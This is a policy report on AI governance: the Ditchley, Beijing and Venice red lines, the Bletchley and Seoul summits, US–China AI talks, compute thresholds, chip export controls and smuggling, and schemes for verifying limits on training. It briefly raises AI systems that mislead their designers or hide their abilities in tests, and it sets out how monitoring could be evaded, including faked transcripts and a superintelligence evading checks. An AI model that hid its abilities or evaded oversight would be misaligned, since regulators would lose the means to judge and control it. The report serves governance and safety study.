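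- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other four lines, or how likely it is to do so.

The last red line protects the others, because a model that can hide its abilities during a test would make every other test result worthless. The signatories said developers should have to show convincingly that a system would not cross a red line. They admitted that the methods for this didn't exist yet and asked for money and effort to develop them. They also asked for reporting thresholds, so that governments would hear about large training runs. Nobody had agreed on how much help with a weapon is "substantial", and without numerical limits, a developer and a regulator could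 both accept the red lines and still disagree about whether a model crossed them.

Premier Li Qiang had also spoken of red lines that AI must not cross, at Davos two months earlier, and named human control as one. He spoke after the Ditchley statement and before the Beijing one, so it's hard to say who influenced whom, but Chinese scientists who signed in March could at least cite their own premier.

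In September 2024 the group met again in Venice. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the meeting to the manifesto by Einstein and Russell that led to Pugwash. Gardels is not a neutral observer, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, whose building hosted the meeting. The Venice statement dealt with what should happen if the dangers arrived before governments were ready. Its signatories wanted countries to agree on emergency preparations whether or not they thought advanced AI was near, and proposed an international body to bring together national safety authorities. Each country would adopt a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure, and tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance). Developers would have to convince their own governments that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing.

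They also asked states, companies and philanthropists to set up funds for independent research on safety and verification. They hoped that states could eventually check one another's safety claims, including claims about how a system had been developed. The Pugwash scientists could offer ministers a sealed seismic station in 1962, but the scientists in Venice had no such instrument and could only ask for money to invent one. A fourth statement followed in Shanghai in 2025.

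### Bletchley and Seoul

Sunak's summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. He invited China despite objections from some in his own party. At the opening, Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, stressed human control and a greater say for developing countries, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and supported continued research and an "inclusive global dialogue".

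The declaration was not binding. On the second day a smaller group, without China, agreed that governments should help to test new models before release. China and the United States later supported each other's non-binding resolutions at the UN. In March 2024 China joined more than 120 countries in co-sponsoring an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI.

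At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, and four more companies joined later. Each agreed to say what level of severe risk from its models it would consider intolerable, and how it would keep the risk below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. This was the first time that American and Chinese companies had both publicly accepted that there were models they should not build. The signatories were to publish their rules by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025.

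In March 2025 METR, an independent American institute that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies, all among the 20 signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before Seoul, so the promise required little more of them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls compliance around the world "patchy" and reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies had signed a separate set of domestic commitments, which had no deadline. DeepSeek signed them but was missing when an industry group renewed them the following year.

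Each company set its own thresholds, judged whether its models had reached them, and could rewrite its policy later, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. By the end of 2024, no signatory had announced that it was giving up a model because the risk was intolerable. No model might have been dangerous enough, or the thresholds might have been too high. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because the commitments gave them no right to check.

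### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first meeting took place six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese protested against Washington's "restrictions and pressure". Geopolitechs interprets this complaint as including American limits on AI chip exports.

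The delegations reflected this difference. China's foreign ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge, with the technology and internet ministries in support. The American delegation included the director of the US AI Safety Institute, the government body for testing models. Concordia takes this as a sign that the talks may have covered catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The two governments also disagreed about who should set AI rules. China wanted the UN to have the central role, while the Americans avoided endorsing that and were wary even of words such as "rules" and "standards".

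The meeting produced no joint statement and set no date for a second one. Observers disagree about how bad that was. Geopolitechs thought the tone fairly positive and saw the meeting as preparation for later ones. Hass, speaking to Brookings in 2026, called it "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which had left each side with its own idea of the agenda. His verdict should be treated with a little caution, since he wasn't in government at the time and helps run an unofficial alternative. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) says that the meeting followed months of preparation and that nobody had expected firm results. Both accounts of the preparation may be right, since officials can spend months arranging to meet without settling what to discuss. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander,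 2026) also says that the meeting stalled, and recommends that each delegation pair senior officials with real technical experts.

### The nuclear statement

In Lima on 16 November 2024, at their last meeting as presidents, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together, and it remained the most concrete result of official US–China talks on AI under Biden.

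People often overstate what the two countries promised. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, for example, writes that they agreed to limit the integration of AI into the control systems for nuclear weapons. The wording the White House published covered only the decision to use the weapons. It did not mention the systems that detect an attack or advise a president on how to respond, where a mistaken AI could do a lot of damage even if a human makes the final choice. Neither government was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles, so the promise probably did not require either of them to change its plans.

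It also included no way to check compliance. Lu had said in the Brookings discussion that governments spent years agreeing on responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but ended up accusing one another of breaking the norms because nobody could easily verify who was following them. He hoped that AI safety would go better because it is a more technical subject and no country wants to lose control of its own systems. That is a reason to expect some restraint even without inspectors, though more where countries fear accidents than where they want an advantage.

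### Did the unofficial talks prepare the official ones?

Several participants say that the Track 2 talks influenced the official ones. A former American official who took part in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been among the seven results of the 2023 summit without Track 2. The former official argued that the subject is complicated and that officials have to be comfortable with it before they recommend it to a president. Kahl told the Brookings audience that the two teams had agreed on human control of nuclear launches and that the presidents had then endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, the Australian businessman whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the talks, said that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". China-US Focus says more generally that Track 2 laid an important foundation for the official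 dialogue.

Forrest's version is the weakest. The two teams published the glossary in August 2024, but Brookings had announced the teams' shared view on nuclear weapons months earlier. None of the first six terms they discussed was about nuclear weapons.

Kahl's sequence is correct, since the experts stated their position publicly before the presidents did. But the American government had reached that position without them. In 2022 it promised, in its review of nuclear policy, to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and it made a similar commitment jointly with Britain and France. In November 2023, days before the summit near San Francisco, the *South China Morning Post* reported that Biden and Xi were about to make a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, a year before they did. The White House's description of the Lima meeting cited the official dialogue on AI and the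 two UN resolutions as background but did not mention Track 2.

If the unofficial talks changed anyone's mind about nuclear weapons, it was more likely in Beijing, where there is little public documentation. Xiao and Zhu describe official observers and summary reports, which shows that both governments knew what the experts were saying. DefenseScoop reports that the American team also met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to meet them again afterwards. The experts' ideas could have influenced the governments through these contacts, but this evidence doesn't show that they did. In its April 2024 report, Tsinghua CISS mentions the presidents' decision to start official talks but doesn't claim credit for it.

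By November 2023, there were plenty of other reasons for AI to be on the summit agenda. ChatGPT was nearly a year old, the heads of the leading laboratories had warned that AI could cause human extinction, and both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks before. It is still plausible that Track 2 made officials less nervous about the subject. Former officials are well placed to notice this, but they also have an interest in believing their work mattered. Edelman makes a smaller claim than most, that Track 2 can offer governments better ideas than they would otherwise have.

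Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials with experience of dialogue with China and six people involved in Track 2 or AI safety to rate the chances of progress on twelve topics for official talks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix security flaws in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about nearly everything. A poll of thirteen people, mostly Kimmel's own contacts, is weak evidence, but the one subject on which the presidents agreed in 2024 was among the two that the former officials favoured. Nobody has evidence that the unofficial talks changed either government's position on a subject where its officials were unwilling.

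The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a second round of talks on AI, but Biden left office before it happened, and the Trump administration showed little interest at first. Brookings and Tsinghua continued to meet but could not keep the official channel open. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls it "remarkable" that the world's two leading AI powers went more than two years without another official dialogue.

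## Limits on chips and training compute, 2022–2026

While experts and diplomats talked, governments wrote two kinds of limit into law. One imposes duties on anyone who trains a model above a compute threshold. The other restricts exports of the chips needed for large training runs. Governments adopted both without negotiating with a rival.

### What happens above a compute threshold

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the US government when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to share their safety test results and explain how they protected the model's weights. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. By then the EU had adopted a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in its AI Act. California and New York later used Biden's figure.

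| Law | Threshold | What the developer must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Tell the government about training, test results and security | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety plan, report critical incidents | In force |
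| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In both states the main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

All of these thresholds trigger reporting or safety duties, not a halt. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but the company could still train it and sell it elsewhere. New York's legislature came closer to a halt when it voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it dropped the ban in amendments agreed with the governor.

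The thresholds are also high. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, falls below both the EU and California thresholds, and as methods improve, more capable models will too. No developer is publicly known to have made a model smaller, or delayed it, to avoid these duties. The duties might still help a future halt, because they make companies measure their training compute and give European officials a list of the largest models on the market.

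### Chips for China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. The controls bind sellers, including foreign companies that resell American chips, but don't limit what a Chinese laboratory may train. Chinese law doesn't forbid reselling a banned chip inside China.

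Nvidia soon designed chips to fit the rules. The 2022 controls covered only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nvidia's A800 and H800 did arithmetic about as fast as the banned A100 and H100 but had slower connections. BIS restricted the A800 and H800 in 2023, and Nvidia produced the weaker H20. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government required a licence for them in April 2025. The US government relented in July, but China then restricted imports.

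Biden's last attempt was much broader. A week before he left office, BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) set out the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. America's closest allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, China and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy none, and dozens of countries in between had national caps. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this system to Allied rationing in the First World War. The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*.

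The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before most of its duties began. It could still restrict individual models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required a licence to export Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Without the rule, however, it was no longer clear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad needed licences to receive chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026) reports that BIS took until 31 May 2026 to confirm that they did, but BIS (2026) let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had.

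Meanwhile Trump had decided to let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200, which is one generation behind the company's Blackwell line, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of license applications. A seller could ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples, and the buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

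Many in Congress disliked the sales. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that a House committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block licences. The conditions made approvals difficult and Beijing seemed reluctant to buy, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). By late November Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China.

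### Chips that China rents

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer received no chip, software or technology. A chip could therefore sit in Johor, Malaysia, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as the investor Stephen Wu wrote in The Korea Times.

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule requiring exporters to get a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS set it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips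 Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would start monitoring at 16 H100s.

At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would need about five months to train an equivalent of DeepSeek-R1, a year to reach the EU's threshold and more than ten years to reach California's. So without a licence, a Chinese company can still rent enough chips in one place to train a useful model, but not a frontier one.

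The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, its operator needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already do so have 90 days to get one. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list.

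The rule took effect on 19 November, too recently to have measurably slowed anyone, and a court may still narrow it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had asked Congress for power over remote access, which suggests BIS thought it lacked that power. Congress has not passed the bill.

### How many chips got through

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls depend on someone being able to check where chips go after a sale, but provide no way to do so. Investigators have usually discovered smuggling months or years later, from shipping and payment records. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server company. According to *5G CATS* (2026), the indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers reached China through Malaysia and Singapore.

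A larger case involves three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors say that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a company in Southeast Asia, and that much of the equipment then went to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that the defendants allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers.

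The most detailed estimate of the total comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, an American research institute, which used two methods. It first added up public allegations of smuggling, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of that many H100s) by the end of 2025. It lowered this figure to account for allegations that might be false and shipments that might have failed, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It also made a separate estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell.

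The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI guessed that about a quarter is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for about 90% of the computing power in its list of smuggling allegations, most of which had not been proved in court.

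Other estimates look similar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) used press reports and listings on Chinese online marketplaces to estimate that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. A ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also based its count of dealers on the CNAS model, so the agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it seems.

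Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, though customs records often differ for more ordinary reasons.

Some claims are far higher or lower. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that China has enough restricted Nvidia hardware to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts that to as many as 1.5 million of Nvidia's newer chips, but SemiAnalysis hasn't published a chip count. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, for *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, that diversion amounted to less than half of one percent in recent court cases, a figure that leaves out any diversion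 prosecutors haven't found. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the non-profit C4ADS traced only $13.4 million of chips through several Asian countries, but C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chip.

### Has China slowed down?

The controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, where smuggled servers may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Chinese developers would hardly pay that if domestic chips were as good, and of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that restrictions on chipmaking equipment also raise the cost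 of mass-producing substitutes, and that the software for Chinese chips is unreliable.

Stricter controls could do more. Expansión cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 under a perfect ban, with no American chips reaching China even through smuggling.

Yet Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek have all released strong models, and an analyst quoted in The Korea Times says Chinese developers still train on the best Nvidia chips. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the controls encourage competitors such as Huawei, though he also has a financial interest in selling chips.

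The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody knows by how many months. Chinese models would presumably have lagged behind American ones for other reasons too, and no one can observe how the same companies would have done with unrestricted access to chips.

### Timing a chip's reply

Smugglers would find it harder to hide exported chips if the chips' locations could be verified. GPS is unsuitable because its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading proposal instead estimates a chip's location from the time a message takes to travel.

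A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, internet signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go both ways, so a round trip of t milliseconds gives a maximum distance in kilometres of

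d = (200 × t) / 2 = 100t.

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it, so it can't be in mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away at its closest point. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from Shanghai or from a nearby chip with a bad connection, so it only gives inspectors a reason to look for the chip.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100. The method can't detect chips in a warehouse or in transit, and a capable adversary might distort the timing or take over a landmark server. It also can't show who is using a chip, so a chip in Johor would pass the check even if a company in Shenzhen were renting it.

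The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. A House committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, points out that the committee's text lets officials choose periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman objects that owners could move chips before an expected audit.

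The US semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet the requirements, according to his account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), but they never put this in writing. In late November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud customers to install software that can track its chips.

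By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. They also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. None of the three was yet law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

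China objected to chip tracking before any American law required it. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, soon after the United States agreed to let sales resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls to put tracking in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any back door or "kill switch".

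Beijing had some reason to worry, because IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for such checks, said that regulators might lock or slow down chips found in forbidden places once engineers had developed a way to do it. To accept location checks as part of a mutual halt, China would need proof that they only verified location. It would also need a similar way to check on American chips.

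### Bargaining power or containment

Supporters of the controls see them as a way to slow proliferation while governments work out what to do about dangerous AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Belfield calling them "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer American lead would give the United States time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Avellar and Grunewald say that enforcing export controls could test methods that a later international agreement would need.

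The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation is incomplete. The nuclear treaty promised states without the bomb peaceful technology and eventual disarmament in return for their restraint, but American controls impose no limits on American laboratories. BIS justified its H200 rule by "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". A proposal for both countries to slow down can easily look to China like another attempt to preserve that superiority, especially while the United States is ahead. Chinese officials had already complained about American restrictions at the Geneva talks in 2024.

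The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen that week, and China's account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety without mentioning chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

The claim about bargaining power is harder to support because Washington has not publicly offered to relax the controls in exchange for limits on dangerous AI. When Trump allowed H200 sales, he asked for a quarter of the revenue. He has also suggested China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. As Huawei's chips improve, both the leverage and the share of China's computing power that anyone could check through Nvidia will shrink.

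## How compliance could be checked: the designs of 2023–2025

A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is computing. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would need to know both, and they would have to find out without taking away model weights or training data. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups of researchers worked out how inspectors might do this. All of their designs rely on the fact that a large training run needs a lot of hardware.

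### Snapshots, samples and transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and detailed scheme for checking compliance with a limit on AI training. Chinchilla was a language model trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The scheme is designed to catch a developer that wants to break the limit, but only if it can still appear to comply.

The check begins on the chip, where the firmware (built-in control software) pauses the work at random moments, about once every ten days, and copies whatever part of the model's weights is in memory. The random timing stops the developer from preparing harmless weights to be copied. The developer keeps the copy, and the firmware stores only a hash, a short code calculated from it. In practice nobody can find different weights that give the same hash, so the developer can't later substitute another model.

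Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips. They check each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Someone with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its security, but rarely without leaving visible damage. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in the building can remove the storage drives and send the chips to a neutral site.

A small sample is enough when the run is large. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, and 29,000 of them are working on a run that has already passed the legal limit. Over the next 30 days, each of those chips has a 95% chance (1 − e⁻³) of taking at least one snapshot. A chip picked at random therefore has a chance r of about 0.29 × 0.95, or 27.5%, of holding evidence. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need to examine s chips, where

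s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − r).

For a 90% chance, inspectors would need to examine eight chips. If the same 29,000 chips were hidden among ten million, inspectors would need to examine more than 800.

Inspectors cannot prove a violation from snapshots taken before the run reached the limit, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit, though inspectors could compensate by setting their own threshold below the limit.

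Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching any training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 nuclear inspectors in 2021. Smaller runs take more inspectors to catch, so under the same assumptions, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, would require about 2,300.

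At this point the inspectors have only the hash of a fragment of a model. The developer now has to show that the fragment came from a permitted run. It does so with a training transcript, which contains the data in the order the model received it, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Repeating the entire run would cost as much as the original, and tiny differences between machines would still make the results drift apart. Inspectors instead choose a few saved copies, Wᵢ, and repeat only the k training steps that led to the next copy, Wᵢ₊ₖ. If their own result is W′ᵢ₊ₖ, they accept the segment when

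‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε,

where ε allows for differences between machines.

They would do this on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer loads the real data there, and the inspectors learn only whether the transcript matches the hash and whether the run obeyed the rules. The rules could cover total training compute, the type of data, or how well the finished model does on a test.

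This last step is the weakest. Researchers have already faked transcripts that passed earlier versions of the test, and a government might spend more on a convincing fake than it spent on the training. Shavit left designing a provably secure test as an open problem. Inspectors would have an advantage because the developer must commit to a transcript before knowing which checks the inspectors will use. The IAEA keeps some of its methods secret for similar reasons. Making the developer commit to its data before training starts would also help, but it is unclear how to do that for reinforcement learning, in which the model's actions produce some of the data during training.

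Random samples are useful only if inspectors have a complete list of chips to sample from. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips, so Shavit proposed that an international body record each chip from the factory to its final owner. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible.

The scheme has large gaps. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them. Scientists also use the same chips for climate models and other work that the firmware can't reliably distinguish from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Shavit concedes that the guarantee would then cover only the chips an owner allowed inspectors to monitor. The scheme also does nothing about a finished model once its weights have spread.

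### What inspectors could check first

Scher and Thiergart started from what one government might want to confirm about another and asked how soon it could. They assumed that a cheating state could spend billions, but also that governments would be as determined to cooperate as the United States was to act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The table lists their three policy goals and the main methods for each, as they judged them in late 2024.

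| What a government wants to confirm | Methods it could use within about a year | Methods that need longer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Ownership registry, inspectors who count chips, cameras | Location signals (2–4 years), tamper-evident chips (1–5 years) |
| That known chips aren't training a large model | Logs of chip use, limits on links between chips, switching chips off | Re-running samples of the work (1–5 years), secure monitoring processors (2–5 years), chips that can only do inference (1–4 years) |
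| That test results belong to the right model | The developer's own report, which proves little | Hardware that confirms the tested and deployed models match (1–4 years) |

Governments that can't wait for new technology can give inspectors more access instead. An inspector who reads the code running on a chip needs no special hardware. But Scher and Thiergart expect that in the kind of crisis that would lead to a halt, that code would be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

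The method they consider most promising for the near term is to divide a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. A group could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth. It couldn't easily join a large training run, in which groups have to keep exchanging huge updates to the weights. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement without reading any code, by looking at the cables and leaving cameras in place. The slow connections would also block some legitimate work with images and video, and the method would fail if developers learned to train with much less communication between groups.

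Inspectors could also measure a chip's power use from outside, since training and inference tend to draw power differently. Used alone, this check is easy to defeat, because a state could disguise its training with a modest loss of speed. The evidence would be stronger if inspectors first reviewed the code for a permitted task and recorded its normal power use. They could then monitor power use alone and review the code again only when the pattern changed.

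A data centre operator would combine such evidence through compute accounting, adding up all the work that inspectors had confirmed and arguing that too little capacity was left for a forbidden run. This is difficult because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector can't immediately tell whether the difference is ordinary repetition or a second, undeclared job.

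For the third goal, the hardware would calculate a hash of the model when evaluators test it and another when the developer deploys it. If the hashes match, the deployed model is the one the evaluators tested. That matters for red lines on what a model can do, but it doesn't show that the test measured the model's abilities accurately, since a developer could make the model perform badly on purpose.

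Scher and Thiergart thought verification was probably feasible even at short notice if governments accepted intrusive inspections, but most of the methods they reviewed needed years of further research. They didn't expect the methods to work against a superintelligent system that was trying to evade them.

### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines how such methods could back one another up. Its lead author is the same Baker who drew lessons from nuclear arms control. The paper draws on 18 interviews with experts and covers only activity on the scale of thousands of chips running for months.

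They describe six "layers" of verification, three technical and three that depend on people.

| Layer | What it observes | What it could miss alone | How ready its authors think it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip's own record of its work | Work on older, insecure chips, or on chips with a hidden flaw from an untrusted supplier | Some features are already common, but serious security problems remain |
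| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Work that doesn't cross the tapped connections | Could fit existing chips; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals, compared with declared work | Small jobs within the margin of error | Could fit existing chips; technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | What staff know and choose to report | A project run by a few loyal people | Could start soon, effectiveness unclear |
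| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | Staff who lie well | Simple and has precedents, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer networks | Whatever the other state hides well; outsiders also can't easily check the findings | Has precedents and may need no consent, effectiveness unclear |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that using several would provide useful redundancy. They use satellite images and public records only as supplements, because these are less robust.

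Redundancy would help a great deal if the layers were independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation. The chance that all six would miss it is then 0.7⁶, or about 12%. With only the three that rely on people, it would be about 34%. But the layers are likely to fail together. A state that can frighten its engineers out of reporting a secret project can also coach them for interviews. Taps and sensors both rely on trusted clusters, so a flaw in those clusters might weaken both.

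Baker and colleagues also split verification into parts, all of which have to succeed. Inspectors must confirm that declared models and their outputs came from the declared work and that the models have the required properties. They must account for all the capacity in known data centres and rule out hidden ones. A cheat would exploit the weakest part, so excellent monitoring of declared sites doesn't make up for a poor search for undeclared ones.

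They conclude that states could eventually be confident in such a system. But they expect determined states to be able to get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress on the problems they list. Checking a halt agreed at short notice would therefore depend mostly on spies and on staff willing to talk.

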